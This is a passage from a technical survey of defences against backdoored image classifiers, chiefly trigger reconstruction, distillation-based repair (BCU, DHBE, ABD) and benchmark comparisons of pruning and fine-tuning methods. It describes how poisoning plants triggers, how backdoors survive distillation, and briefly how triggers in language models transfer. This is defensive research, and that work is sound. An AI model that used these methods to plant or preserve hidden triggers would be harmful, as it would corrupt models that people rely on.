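where p is the number of values in the latent vector, and Γ extends the factorial to fractions. With p = 100, L = 1 and B = 10 (the typical length of a random vector with 100 values), this is below 10⁻¹⁰⁰. A larger L makes it smaller still. No real GAN trains to that precision, so the theorem does not exclude triggered images from generators used in practice. The experiments are the better evidence.

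The proof also assumes that triggered images are at least a distance of 1 from every clean image. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a trigger that changes every value in a 32 by 32 colour image by less than 0.018 (about 4 brightness levels out of 255) breaks this assumption.

The choice of latent space also affects which images a search can reconstruct. Abdal, Qin and Wonka (2019), in *Image2StyleGAN*, searched for latent vectors that would make a StyleGAN trained only on human faces reproduce other pictures. This was difficult with the generator's ordinary inputs, but when they gave each of its 18 layers a separate vector, it reproduced cats, cars and paintings reasonably well. A search with that much freedom is no longer confined to images like the training data. The reproductions lost small details, though, so a similar search might also lose a small trigger.

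### When the generator is poisoned or is not a GAN

Another assumption in the argument is that the generator's training images are clean. Chen and colleagues tested this by adding triggered images to the GAN's training data. When 1% or 2% of the training images were poisoned, no generated image contained the trigger, and when 50% were poisoned, only 2% of generated images did. They connect this to earlier findings that GANs often leave out objects that are complex or rare in their training data.

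Diffusion models, which produce an image by removing noise step by step, behave differently. Pan, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *From Trojan Horses to Castle Walls*, trained Stable Diffusion on ten classes of ImageNet photographs with 10% of the images poisoned. The trigger appeared in 73.4% of the images the model generated for the target class. With ten classes of about equal size, only about half of the training images labelled as that class would have contained it. An attacker could also deliberately release a poisoned generator. Lu, Li and colleagues (2025) show in *Data-Chain Backdoor* that classifiers trained on such a generator's output can inherit its backdoor.

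Even a generator trained on ordinary pictures can produce trigger-like patterns when a backdoored classifier guides it and the search aims for the trigger itself. *DISTIL* (Mirzaei, Taghavi et al., 2025) starts a pretrained diffusion model from random noise and uses the suspect classifier's gradients to steer each step towards a possible target class and away from another class. The resulting patterns closely resemble the real triggers. This does not contradict the GAN theorem, because *DISTIL* uses a diffusion model and does not search for a realistic image of the target class.

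DISTIL repairs the classifier by adding these patterns to real images, keeping the correct labels, and fine-tuning on the result. The search for the trigger needs no real data, but the repair uses 1% of the clean training set. Over ten CIFAR-10 backdoors, accuracy after repair averaged 88.0% and ASR averaged 8.6%.

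## Distillation with unlabelled or generated images

The repairs described so far prune the suspect model or train it further. Distillation instead trains a second network, the student, to reproduce the outputs of the suspect model, the teacher, and the defender keeps only the student. The teacher's outputs replace labels, so the defender can use unlabelled images, including generated ones.

### Why a student should not learn the backdoor, and why it might

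Suppose a teacher classifies every image with a white square in the corner as "ship". If a student starts from random weights and is trained on the teacher's outputs only for images without the square, it gets no evidence linking the square to ships, so the square should seldom change its prediction.

This argument assumes that the student starts without the backdoor and that the teacher's outputs contain no trace of it. But a few thousand images are too few to train a good network from scratch, so a repair often starts the student from the teacher's weights, which contain the backdoor. Images without the trigger can also weakly activate the neurons that detect it, which slightly raises the teacher's score for "ship", and over thousands of images the student may learn the same link. Generated images add another risk, because a search for images on which teacher and student disagree may produce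 the trigger.

### Resetting weights before copying

*Backdoor Cleansing with Unlabeled Data*, by Pang, Sun and colleagues, introduces BCU, a method that starts the student as a copy of the teacher and then replaces randomly chosen weights in each layer with new random values. On ResNet-18, the share replaced is 1% in the first layers and grows to 3%, 9% and finally 27% in the last two of the network's eight blocks. Those two blocks hold about three quarters of the weights, so BCU resets about a fifth of the network.

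The reset is necessary because a student that began as an exact copy of the teacher would already match it on every image, so the distillation error would be zero and training would change nothing.

BCU then trains the student to minimise

average over the unlabelled images of KL(p_teacher ‖ p_student), where p[k] = exp(z_k / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

Here z_k is a network's raw score for class k, and KL measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are. The temperature T softens the probabilities. Scores of 8, 4 and 0 become 98.2%, 1.8% and 0.03% at T = 1, but 67%, 24% and 9% at T = 4. The softened probabilities show the student which wrong classes the teacher scores highest, which a plain label does not.

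Pang and colleagues trained 14 backdoored networks for each of six attacks and repaired each one with their method, BCU, using 2,500 unlabelled images that the network had not seen. On CIFAR-10, average ASR fell from 97.2% to 3.7% and average accuracy from 92.7% to 91.6%. ANP, with the same number of labelled images, reached 1.6% ASR and 90.1% accuracy, and I-BAU reached 10.5% and 91.2%. On GTSRB, BCU lowered average ASR to 0.5%, well below any of the six methods that used labels, but those methods kept more accuracy in most cases.

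BCU did less well when the attacker poisoned more of the training data. After the repair, the BadNets trigger still worked on 19.3% of images when 20% of the training images were poisoned, compared with 3.0% when 10% were poisoned. Pang and colleagues suspect that heavy poisoning biases the teacher towards the target class in general, and that the student copies this bias.

### Images from other sources

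The table gives clean accuracy and ASR for CIFAR-10 networks that BCU repaired with images from four sources. The GTSRB and Tiny-ImageNet sets each contain 2,500 images, and the "mixed ImageNet" set contains 20,000 photographs spread evenly over 1,000 classes.

| Attack | Before repair | CIFAR-10 | GTSRB | Tiny-ImageNet | Mixed ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 92.8 / 99.9 | 92.2 / 3.0 | 81.2 / 11.3 | 91.2 / 4.5 | 92.4 / 3.0 |
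| Blended | 94.5 / 100.0 | 93.2 / 4.9 | 82.4 / 6.7 | 92.9 / 61.8 | 93.7 / 11.9 |
| Input-aware | 87.5 / 91.4 | 86.4 / 2.0 | 81.9 / 1.6 | 86.0 / 1.5 | 86.8 / 1.5 |
| Clean-label | 94.5 / 99.6 | 93.2 / 1.8 | 84.5 / 3.5 | 92.8 / 2.0 | 93.7 / 1.5 |
| SIG | 93.7 / 95.1 | 92.6 / 0.9 | 81.5 / 1.0 | 91.9 / 14.6 | 92.9 / 17.8 |
| WaNet | 93.5 / 97.2 | 92.1 / 9.9 | 84.1 / 83.9 | 91.6 / 7.6 | 92.5 / 22.6 |
| Average | 92.7 / 97.2 | 91.6 / 3.7 | 82.6 / 18.0 | 91.1 / 15.3 | 92.0 / 9.7 |

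In distillation, photographs of everyday objects preserve accuracy almost as well as CIFAR-10 images do, but some backdoors survive. Wei and colleagues found nearly the opposite for repairs that train on labelled images, where external photographs mostly reduced accuracy. Distillation probably differs because the teacher's outputs keep the student close to the teacher's behaviour on photographs in general, including part of its response to the trigger.

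When Pang and colleagues increased the number of outside images from 500 to 5,000, accuracy rose, but so did the ASR for Blended, SIG and WaNet. They suggest that some internet images contain faint noise that resembles these triggers. With the total fixed at 2,000 images, the ASR tended to fall as the number of classes grew, so adding classes may help a defender more than adding images.

Giving the student only the teacher's top class instead of its probabilities lowered accuracy by about one point with CIFAR-10 images and two with Tiny-ImageNet. If the softened probabilities carried traces of the backdoor, the ASR should have fallen too. It did for WaNet, from 9.9% to 3.2% with CIFAR-10 images, but for Blended with Tiny-ImageNet it rose from 61.8% to 69.5%.

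### Which weights to reset

Resetting more weights should remove more of the backdoor but also more of what the network has learned about ordinary images. Pang and colleagues tested only part of this trade-off, because they kept the share of weights reset near 20% and varied how those weights were spread across the layers.

When BCU reset shares that grow with depth, it reached an ASR of 3.7% and an accuracy of 91.6%. Resetting larger shares in the early layers instead lowered the ASR to 2.1%, but also lowered accuracy to 86.3%. Early layers detect simple features such as edges, which every class depends on and which are hard for the student to relearn by matching outputs alone.

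A uniform share in every layer gave 3.9% and 91.4%, almost the same as the increasing shares. Sparing the early layers from heavy resets is important, but the exact schedule seems to matter little on this network. The ablation does not include totals such as 10% or 40%, which would show how quickly accuracy falls as the reset grows.

### DHBE and its two generators

BCU still needs pictures. Yan, Li and colleagues (2023), in *DHBE*, use only the suspect model and random noise, so their method is strictly data-free. DHBE, short for Data-free Holistic Backdoor Erasing, trains the student alongside two generators. The image generator G turns random numbers z into whole images, and the trigger generator G_p turns random numbers z′ into small patches. The method uses two losses:

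- imitation: D = average of ‖T(G(z)) − S(G(z))‖₁
- restriction: R = average of ‖S(G(z)) − S(G(z) + G_p(z′))‖₁

T and S are the raw class scores of the teacher and student, and ‖·‖₁ sums the absolute differences. D is large when the student differs from the teacher on generated images, and R is large when a patch changes the student's output.

The student starts as a full copy of the teacher. Each training round then has three steps:

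1. Update the student three times to lower D + λR, with λ = 0.1.
2. Update G to raise D, so that it produces images on which the student still differs from the teacher.
3. Update G_p to raise R, so that it produces the patches to which the student is most sensitive.

D starts at zero because the student and teacher are identical, so at first only R pushes the student away from the teacher. As the student becomes less sensitive to patches, D keeps the student's outputs on other inputs close to the teacher's. The 15,000 rounds took about six hours on one graphics card, while I-BAU, which uses clean images, takes seconds.

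The restriction rests on the assumption that a trigger changes an image far less than a change of class would. Yan and colleagues measure change by summing the differences across all pixel values. On this scale, a 5-by-5-pixel colour patch can change an image by at most 75, while the estimated distance between cats and dogs, the two most similar classes in CIFAR-10, is about 283.

The DHBE paper tests its method on nine CIFAR-10 backdoors, made with three attacks, each using square patches of three sizes. The table gives average clean accuracy and ASR after the repair. The last column shows results for BadNets backdoors when the attacker pastes nine copies of the trigger onto each image instead of one. GDM reconstructs a whole range of possible triggers.

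| Method | Clean images | Accuracy / ASR, nine backdoors | BadNets ASR, one copy → nine copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before repair | – | 95.0 / 87.3 | – |
| Fine-tuning | 2,000 | 90.6 / 14.3 | 2.2 → 60.5 |
| Fine-Pruning | 2,000 | 91.9 / 30.6 | 29.6 → 99.3 |
| Neural Attention Distillation | 2,000 | 90.6 / 3.6 | 3.6 → 62.2 |
| Neural Cleanse, told the target class | 1,000 | 93.4 / 19.7 | 8.7 → 72.1 |
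| GDM, told the target class | 1,000 | 94.2 / 0.3 | 0.4 → 11.6 |
| DHBE | 0 | 94.3 / 1.6 | 0.1 → 1.2 |

DHBE used no clean images and lost less than a point of accuracy. On larger or harder tasks it lost more, up to 4.2 points on Mini-ImageNet, another subset of ImageNet, while the ASR stayed at 6.5% or below. The table's last column also shows that a weakened backdoor can remain when the ASR is low, and that a stronger trigger can still activate it.

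The restriction accounts for much of this. When Yan and colleagues used imitation alone, the students' ASR averaged 50% over many square triggers and was as high as 98% for some. The full method with λ set to zero gave an ASR of 8.9%, because the patched images still pass through the student and alter its batch-normalisation statistics.

All the triggers in these tests were small squares, which favours DHBE because its generator produces small squares. A picture blended in at 20% strength can change a CIFAR-10 image by up to 614 on the same scale, more than the distance between cats and dogs. DHBE may therefore miss backdoors like Blended or WaNet, whose triggers cover the whole image.

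### When backdoors pass to the student

In *Revisiting Data-Free Knowledge Distillation with Poisoned Teachers*, Hong, Zeng and colleagues (2023) studied the case where someone distils a downloaded model only to get a smaller one. Their students have a narrower architecture than the teacher and start without the backdoor, so any backdoor in the finished student must have come through the teacher's outputs.

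They poisoned ten teachers with ten different triggers on CIFAR-10 and distilled each with four kinds of input. The first was 10,000 clean CIFAR-10 images. The second came from ZSKT, which trains a generator to produce images on which teacher and student disagree, much as DHBE does. The third came from CMI, which also optimises its images but adds terms that make them look more realistic. The fourth was small patches cut from a single large photograph.

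With clean CIFAR-10 images, the backdoors mostly did not transfer to the student. Each of the other three methods transferred between three and eight of the ten backdoors with an ASR above 90%. The table gives clean accuracy and ASR for ZSKT, rounded to whole percentages, with and without ABD, the group's countermeasure.

| Trigger | Teacher | ZSKT | ZSKT with ABD | Clean images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
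| BadNets, grid | 92 / 100 | 72 / 97 | 68 / 1 | 75 / 4 |
| Trojan square, 3 × 3 | 93 / 99 | 81 / 97 | 72 / 33 | 73 / 2 |
| Trojan watermark | 94 / 100 | 83 / 94 | 78 / 23 | 78 / 11 |
| Blended | 94 / 100 | 77 / 74 | 72 / 23 | 78 / 4 |
| Trojan square, 8 × 8 | 94 / 100 | 81 / 57 | 75 / 9 | 73 / 18 |
| BadNets, square | 93 / 98 | 81 / 38 | 78 / 2 | 76 / 9 |
| Clean-label | 91 / 94 | 77 / 18 | 67 / 10 | 69 / 2 |
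| l0-inv | 92 / 100 | 73 / 8 | 69 / 0 | 79 / 4 |
| l2-inv | 94 / 100 | 82 / 0 | 71 / 2 | 77 / 1 |
| SIG | 91 / 97 | 78 / 0 | 72 / 0 | 77 / 0 |
| Average | 93 / 99 | 78 / 48 | 72 / 10 | 76 / 6 |

The 48% average for ZSKT is close to the 50% that Yan and colleagues found with unrestricted imitation, although the architectures and most of the triggers differed. Hong and colleagues observe that triggers spread over the whole image mostly fail to transfer to the student, though Blended is an exception.

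Backdoors still transferred when the generated images looked better. With CMI, the BadNets square had an ASR of 95.9%, compared with 37.8% with ZSKT, and the Trojan watermark reached 99.0%. On GTSRB, every backdoor Hong and colleagues tested transferred through ZSKT. They suggest that traffic signs need only simple features, which leaves more of the network free for the trigger. Backdoors transferred less from a deeper teacher, with an ASR of 4.6% for the BadNets grid and 54.5% for the watermark.

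### How the backdoor gets through

For generated images, Hong and colleagues attribute the transfer to the kind of images the generator is trained to produce. Let x be an ordinary image and δ the trigger.

1. The student has no backdoor at first, so its output on x + δ is about the same as on x.
2. The trigger moves the teacher's output to the target class.
3. Teacher and student therefore disagree more on x + δ than on x, and a generator that maximises disagreement can gain by adding something like δ.

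This shows only that the generator may find the trigger, and the generated images do not visibly contain it.

The patches from a photograph need another explanation, because the teacher has no part in making them. Hong and colleagues suggest that the teacher gives uncertain predictions on these unfamiliar images and that some activate the same neurons as the trigger. To test this, they trained a simple classifier to distinguish the teacher's outputs on triggered images from its outputs on clean ones, then counted the patches it classified as triggered. The count was three to four times as high for the Trojan watermark, which passes to the student, as for l0-inv, which does not. This fits their explanation, but the comparison covers only two triggers. The same test on generated images showed no clear pattern.

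### How much the countermeasure helps

ABD has a part for each explanation. To spot suspicious images, it randomly reorders the channels in the teacher's last five convolutional layers. This changes the prediction for most clean images, which depend on many channels, but often not for triggered images, which depend on only a few. ABD discourages the generator from producing images whose predicted class stays the same after the reordering. Patches don't come from a generator, so ABD gives suspicious ones less weight in the distillation.

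Near the end of training, ABD also searches for the single perturbation that changes the student's outputs most, and trains the student to ignore it. This step resembles I-BAU but needs no labels, because it compares the student's outputs with and without the perturbation.

Over the ten triggers, ABD cut the average ASR for ZSKT from 48% to 10% but lowered accuracy by six points. Each part of ABD fails on some backdoors when used alone. For the BadNets grid, reordering alone reduced the ASR from 87.8% to 0.3%, while the perturbation step alone left it at 76.2%. For the watermark, the ASR was 57.0% with reordering alone, 44.1% with the perturbation step alone, and 22.5% with both. With patches from a photograph, ABD lowered the watermark's ASR from 100% to 21.8%, but accuracy fell from 82.3% to 62.3%.

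In practice, ABD also needs some clean images, despite the name "data-free". Hong and colleagues use them to measure clean accuracy, and they restart the distillation without the reordering step when that step reduces clean accuracy too much.

### Trigger-free images and backdoored outputs

These results do not necessarily contradict the claim by Chen and colleagues that images reconstructed with a GAN do not contain the trigger, because the two concern different images. FRED searches a generator trained on clean photographs, and the argument that its images are trigger-free depends on that training. The generators in ZSKT and DHBE learn only from the suspect model and the student, and nothing in their training penalises unrealistic patterns.

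The patches from a photograph are real images without the trigger, yet the watermark still transferred with an ASR of 100%. Trigger-free images can therefore transfer a backdoor when the teacher's outputs serve as the labels. FRED avoids this route because it does not use the suspect model's outputs as labels.

So the findings do not conflict, but trigger-free images are not necessarily safe for distillation. When Yan and colleagues distilled from images they had reconstructed from the suspect model, backdoors passed to the student about as often as with unrestricted imitation. They used inversion methods other than FRED, so it is unclear whether FRED's more stable images would pass on fewer backdoors.

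### Attacks and repairs since 2025

Distillation on clean images can also fail when the attacker plans for it. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested this on ImageNet in *Clean Data Can Still Carry Backdoors*. Ordinary triggers stopped working in the student. Their own attack finds a pattern that many clean images already share, such as a certain look in one corner, and relabels the training images that have it. The attacker can then trigger the backdoor by adding the pattern to any other image. This backdoor survived distillation almost intact because the student learned the teacher's response to the pattern from the clean images. It disappeared when the distillation images excluded the target class.

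Language models show a similar contrast. De Muri, Vero and colleagues (2025), in *Pay Attention to the Triggers*, found that existing backdoors mostly don't transfer to the student in distillation on ordinary text, because their triggers are rare words. Backdoors with triggers made of several common words transferred much more often.

Such attacks may be harder to build than they seem. *BackWeak* (2025) argues that the transfer of backdoors through distillation is inherently delicate, and that some earlier triggers that seemed to survive it are strong enough to fool clean models. A student that misclassifies images containing these triggers may therefore not have inherited a backdoor from its teacher.

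The unlabelled images can introduce a backdoor. Ma (2025), in *How to Backdoor Image Knowledge Distillation*, backdoored students of a clean teacher by adding images to the distillation data that contain a trigger and that the teacher already assigns to the target class. A defender who collects images from the internet for BCU therefore has to trust them, even though BCU ignores their labels.

Distillation repairs a backdoored model more dependably when the defender can find the trigger first. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Backdoors in Masked Diffusion Language Models*, locate the trigger by masking one word of a prompt at a time, then use it to guide distillation from a frozen copy of the suspect model. With 512 unlabelled prompts, this lowered the average attack success rate from 95% to 1%. Huo and Wolter (2025), in *NT-ML*, also repair by distillation, but their defender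 needs both the poisoned training set and a small clean one.

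## How the methods compare at equal data budgets

Most of the results so far come from the people who invented each method, and they chose the attacks, networks and trusted set. A fair comparison gives every method the same suspect models and the same images. Dunnett and colleagues ran the largest such comparison, in the survey that introduced the accuracy reduction ratio and the recovery difference ratio.

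### 288 attack scenarios at three budgets

The benchmark covered 288 scenarios, combining eight attacks, three datasets (CIFAR-10, GTSRB and Tiny-ImageNet), four architectures and three poisoning rates (1%, 5% and 10%). It tested 16 repair methods with 2, 10 and 100 images per class, and repeated each repair ten times with different randomly chosen images, for a total of 122,236 runs. Every method used its default or published settings. The benchmark left out BCU, the distillation method that can use outside images, because a fair test would need several outside datasets.

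No later pruning method had better medians than Fine-Pruning, from 2018, though ANP, CLP, NPD and BNP came close. Fine-Pruning, BNP and CLP all had a low median ASR but left the backdoor working in a sizeable minority of runs.

RNP and Adversarial Weight Masking (AWM) were meant to improve on ANP, but ANP consistently did better than either. RNP and AWM lost little accuracy but left a high median ASR. RNP's default setting may partly explain its high ASR, because it stops pruning once accuracy has fallen by about two points, and on some networks the backdoor may still be intact by then.

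Among the methods that retrain the weights, only FT-SAM and SAU clearly beat plain fine-tuning. Both had a lower median ASR and varied less between runs, but they reduced accuracy more. Neural Attention Distillation (NAD) did about as well as plain fine-tuning, and I-BAU did worse on accuracy, ASR and recovery. Dunnett and colleagues conclude that progress since 2018 is smaller than most papers claim.

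Shrinking the trusted set affected pruning and retraining differently. BNP and ANP had nearly the same accuracy loss and recovery with 2 images per class as with 100, but ANP's median ASR rose. NPD lost more accuracy as the set shrank. FT-SAM, NAD and PBE, which trains on adversarially altered images with their correct labels, lost much more accuracy and recovered fewer triggered images. SAU showed the same pattern but lost less accuracy. Dunnett and colleagues attribute this to overfitting, since these methods limit the perturbation they search for but put no effective limit on how far the weights may move.

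The attack and the network mattered as well:

- Blended and SSBA were the hardest backdoors to remove. Most methods handled triggers that differ from image to image better than fixed ones.
- CLP's accuracy loss varied widely, and its median rose sharply on EfficientNet-B3.
- ANP and NPD left a higher ASR on MobileNetV3 than on the other architectures.
- SAU gave the most even results across architectures.
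- The poisoning rate made little difference to most methods, but FT-SAM's ASR suffered when the attacker had poisoned fewer images.

### Twenty, 100 and 1,000 images in figures

The survey presents its results as plots, which show the ranking clearly but not the exact figures. *Unlearning Backdoor Attacks through Gradient-Based Model Pruning* (Dunnett, Arablouei and colleagues, 2024) gives exact figures at the same three budgets, but for fewer methods and attacks. The method it proposes needs a triggered copy of every clean image, which most defenders would not have, but the other methods it tests use only clean images.

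The table averages their results over four CIFAR-10 backdoors in a PreAct-ResNet18: BadNets, Blended, the low-frequency attack LF, and BPP, which slightly reduces the number of colour levels in an image. Each cell gives clean accuracy, ASR and recovery accuracy in percent, which averaged 92.5, 98.4 and 1.6 before repair.

| Method | 20 images | 100 images | 1,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 78.8 / 52.8 / 31.8 | 89.3 / 53.4 / 40.4 | 91.9 / 43.9 / 50.3 |
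| Fine-Pruning | 83.0 / 27.2 / 48.3 | 88.6 / 28.8 / 53.0 | 91.9 / 24.5 / 58.3 |
| NAD | 61.2 / 41.2 / 29.4 | 88.1 / 51.5 / 41.3 | 91.2 / 32.6 / 59.9 |
| FT-SAM | 47.2 / 5.6 / 41.5 | 81.8 / 3.7 / 69.9 | 91.6 / 5.3 / 79.2 |
| ANP | 85.6 / 21.4 / 62.5 | 85.4 / 3.6 / 75.0 | 86.0 / 1.0 / 78.3 |
| CLP (uses no images) | 90.7 / 72.6 / 23.7 | same | same |

FT-SAM removes the backdoors at every budget, but with 20 images it halves the network's accuracy. With 1,000 images it is the best choice in the table, because it loses less than a point of accuracy. ANP is the better choice with 100 images or fewer. A paper that tests only 5% of the training set, or 2,500 images, would therefore not show ANP ahead on accuracy.

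ANP's accuracy is almost the same at all three budgets, probably because of how the software chooses the pruning threshold. The survey lists an "accuracy ratio" of 0.1 among ANP's settings, which appears to mean that pruning continues until accuracy has fallen by a tenth. For a network that starts at 92.5%, that is a drop of about nine points, and ANP lost about seven. If so, the stopping rule keeps accuracy steady, and accuracy is a poor measure of how well ANP works with scarce data. The effect of scarcity appears in the ASR.

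With 20 images, ANP's ASR averaged 21.4% across four attacks. The trigger still worked on about 2% of images for BadNets and BPP, but on 47.1% for Blended and 33.8% for LF. For LF, the standard deviation over five runs was 30.9 points, so the repair's success depended heavily on which 20 images the defender had.

On the BadNets backdoor, ANP did much better in Dunnett and colleagues' tests than in Chai and Chen's one-image-per-class test. Accuracy after repair was 84.4% and ASR 2.4%, compared with 60.4% and 32.8% for Chai and Chen. Both used ten images to find the neurons to prune, but Dunnett and colleagues held back another ten to check accuracy. That check may have kept ANP from pruning too much, though the networks also differed.

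Recovery accuracy shows damage that ASR misses. After FT-SAM repaired the Blended network with 1,000 images, the network classified 91.8% of clean images correctly but only 57.8% of triggered images. It still put 12.8% of triggered images in the target class and the remaining 29% in other wrong classes. ANP left more, about 36%, in other wrong classes.

The ranking also changes with the network. In a VGG-19, Fine-Pruning left the Blended trigger working on at least 97% of images at every budget, compared with 13% to 15% in the PreAct-ResNet18. FT-SAM with 100 images kept more accuracy than ANP on the VGG-19 (87.0% against 83.7%, averaged over BadNets, Blended and BPP) but left a higher ASR (13.4% against 2.6%). On GTSRB, FT-SAM and ANP both had trouble with EfficientNet-B3 and MobileNetV3.

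### Re-tests on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet

Most of these comparisons use small images and few classes. Abad and colleagues re-tested published defences on MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-1K, which has over a million photographs in 1,000 classes. They used five attacks, four architectures and several poisoning rates. They ran each defence with the default settings in its official code, so the data budgets were not equal. Their results show how the defences perform when someone runs the released code unchanged on a new task.

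The table gives averages over architectures and attacks. The columns marked "no attack" show clean accuracy when the defence runs on a network without a backdoor. The other columns give accuracy and ASR with 5% of the training images poisoned. Undefended clean networks averaged about 80% accuracy on CIFAR-100 and 69% on ImageNet.

| Defence | CIFAR-100, no attack | CIFAR-100, 5% poisoned | ImageNet, no attack | ImageNet, 5% poisoned |
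|---|---|---|---|---|
| NAD | 68.3 | 61.8 / 20.5 | 0.1 | 0.1 / 50.0 |
| I-BAU | 39.6 | 38.6 / 25.9 | 1.2 | 1.7 / 4.4 |
| Meta-Sift | 12.6 | 12.2 / 47.5 | 70.9 | 71.1 / 0.5 |

On ImageNet, NAD and I-BAU ruined the networks even when there was no backdoor to remove, which suggests that the cause was the methods' default settings rather than the attacks. NAD's average ASR on ImageNet was 50.0% at three of the four poisoning rates and 42.9%, or three sevenths, at the fourth. We would expect such simple fractions if each ruined network assigned every image to the same class and that class was the target in about half the runs.

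Other defences kept accuracy but failed to stop the attack. On ImageNet, BadExpert, which tries to detect triggered inputs, kept 76.9% accuracy but left an attack success rate (ASR) of 69.0%. Meta-Sift, which picks a clean subset out of poisoned training data, was the only defence with both high accuracy and an ASR near zero on ImageNet.

Meta-Sift's ImageNet result is hard to interpret because the method kept only 9% to 13% accuracy on CIFAR-100. A network trained from scratch on a small sifted set would do badly, so if the ImageNet networks started from good pretrained weights, the result may come more from those weights than from the sifting. Meta-Sift also needs the poisoned training set, so it does not help someone who has only the finished model.

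Abad and colleagues also measured how much each defence's ASR varied between datasets. I-BAU was among the three most consistent, but its ASR on ImageNet was low because it wrecked the network. They acknowledge that the default settings probably made several defences look worse than they could be. For example, tuning I-BAU's learning rate for ImageNet might prevent the collapse, and a defender with clean images could at least notice it.

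Results from a single run can also be misleading. Abad and colleagues ran each defence ten times to remove a BadNets backdoor on CIFAR-100. Clean accuracy stayed stable for most defences, but the attack success rate fluctuated widely for more than half.

### OTBR against methods that had clean data

Data-free methods are at a disadvantage when compared with methods that receive clean images. Lin and colleagues compared the data-free method OTBR with six earlier methods, five of which need data. Four of those five received 5% of the training set, and RNP received 0.5%. The table shows clean accuracy and ASR averaged over seven attacks on CIFAR-10, five on Tiny-ImageNet and four on CIFAR-100, all on PreAct-ResNet18.

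| Method | Clean data | CIFAR-10 | Tiny-ImageNet | CIFAR-100 | Successes out of 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before repair | – | 92.3 / 97.2 | 56.3 / 99.2 | 66.4 / 95.3 | – |
| Fine-Pruning | 5% | 92.2 / 58.7 | 52.3 / 52.9 | 65.5 / 6.8 | 8 |
| NAD | 5% | 92.1 / 36.2 | 47.0 / 12.1 | 67.9 / 30.3 | 9 |
| ANP | 5% | 92.1 / 36.5 | 52.2 / 20.3 | 61.8 / 9.9 | 10 |
| I-BAU | 5% | 88.2 / 19.4 | 52.0 / 85.2 | 63.5 / 39.5 | 5 |
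| RNP | 0.5% | 89.6 / 19.4 | 28.4 / 0.0 | 57.3 / 23.2 | 7 |
| CLP | none | 90.1 / 75.0 | 56.2 / 80.8 | 55.5 / 90.7 | 2 |
| OTBR | none | 88.6 / 5.8 | 53.8 / 0.8 | 64.1 / 3.4 | 16 |

Success again means an ASR below 20% and an accuracy loss of less than ten points. This is a loose standard on Tiny-ImageNet, where ten points is almost a fifth of the network's accuracy, but the ranking is the same under a stricter one. If success requires an ASR below 10% and a loss of less than five points, OTBR still succeeds in 11 cases, ANP in 7 and every other method in at most 5.

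The choice of baselines matters more. Lin and colleagues omit FT-SAM and SAU, the two retraining methods that did best in the survey by Dunnett and colleagues, although both appeared in 2023 and they cite them. They omit DHBE and the countermeasure ABD, which also aim to work without data, so the only data-free baseline is CLP.

The results also depend on how the rival methods are set up, most clearly for ANP. Lin and colleagues gave it 2,500 images to remove the Blended backdoor on CIFAR-10, and it kept 93.0% accuracy but left an ASR of 84.9%. Dunnett and colleagues gave it 1,000 images for a Blended backdoor in the same architecture, trained with the same benchmark software and with nearly identical starting figures. ANP kept 86.6% accuracy and left an ASR of 3.6%. It had pruned much further, which removed the backdoor but lowered accuracy by about six more points. ANP's 10 successes out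 of 16 therefore reflect one rather cautious way of running it.

A rough comparison with FT-SAM is also possible, because both groups repaired BadNets, Blended and LF backdoors in this architecture, and the initial accuracies of their networks were within half a point of each other. The table averages clean accuracy and ASR over those three attacks.

| Method | Clean images | Accuracy / ASR |
|---|---|---|
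| OTBR | 0 | 89.9 / 4.1 |
| FT-SAM | 100 | 79.6 / 4.4 |
| FT-SAM | 1,000 | 91.2 / 6.2 |
| ANP | 100 | 85.5 / 4.6 |
| ANP | 1,000 | 86.1 / 1.3 |

On these attacks, OTBR without any images did about as well as FT-SAM with 1,000, and it kept more accuracy than either data-dependent method did with 100. This supports the claim that data-free repair can compete with data-dependent repair on CIFAR-10 when the defender has few images. However, the comparison covers only three attacks, and the OTBR results come from the paper that introduced the method.

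The comparison between OTBR and CLP depends heavily on the architecture. CLP failed on 14 of the 16 PreAct-ResNet18 networks, but Lin and colleagues also tried two plain ResNet-18 networks, the design on which Zheng and colleagues developed CLP. On the one with a BadNets backdoor, CLP kept 91.5% accuracy and left an ASR of 9.0%, while OTBR kept 84.6% and left 8.1%. On the one with an input-aware backdoor, the two methods were nearly equal. CLP may do so badly on PreAct-ResNet18 because its score multiplies a convolution's weights by the scale of the batch normalisation that follows it, whereas PreAct-ResNet18 applies batch normalisation before each convolution. This cannot be the whole reason, because CLP also fails against several attacks on VGG-19, where normalisation follows each convolution.

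### The methods and their budgets

The next table compares developers' figures with independent ones. All are clean accuracy and ASR on CIFAR-10, averaged across attacks, except that the developers' results for I-BAU, FT-SAM and SAU cover one attack each. Before repair, most networks had 91% to 95% accuracy, but the AWM networks had about 88% and the I-BAU network had 85%. The AWM test counted target-class images in the ASR, so a perfect repair would still leave an ASR of about 10%. A dash means that none of the re-tests by Dunnett, Abad, Lin and their colleagues included the method.

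| Method | Inputs used | Labels | Source of inputs | Developers' result | Independent result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AWM | 10 | yes | same as training data | 75.1 / 9.8 | worse than ANP in the 288 scenarios |
| ANP | 500 | yes | same | 92.5 / 1.2 | 86.0 / 1.0 with 1,000 images; 92.1 / 36.5 with 2,500 |
| RNP | 500 | yes | same | 92.2 / 5.0 | 89.6 / 19.4 with 250 images |
| I-BAU | 5,000 | yes | same | 83.6 / 3.4 | 88.2 / 19.4 with 2,500 images |
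| FT-SAM | 2,500 | yes | same | 90.2 / 1.2 | 91.6 / 5.3 with 1,000 images; 47.2 / 5.6 with 20 |
| SAU | 2,500 | yes | same | 86.8 / 0.7 | better than fine-tuning on ASR in the 288 scenarios |
| BCU | 2,500 | no | same | 91.6 / 3.7 | – |
| BCU | 20,000 | no | ImageNet photographs | 92.0 / 9.7 | – |
| FRED | generated | from the search | generator trained on other photographs | 81.0 / 6.1 | – |
| CLP | none | – | – | 93.4 / 2.8 | accuracy 58.0 to 90.7, ASR 2.4 to 75.0 |
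| Clean and Compact | none | – | – | 91.8 / 2.2 | – |
| DHBE | random noise | – | – | 94.3 / 1.6 | – |
| OTBR | random noise | random | – | 88.6 / 5.8 | – |

In the developers' column, the strictly data-free methods do as well as those that use hundreds or thousands of clean images. CLP is the only strictly data-free method in the table with independent results, and they range from excellent to useless. Newer data-free methods may hold up better, but none of the independent tests included them.

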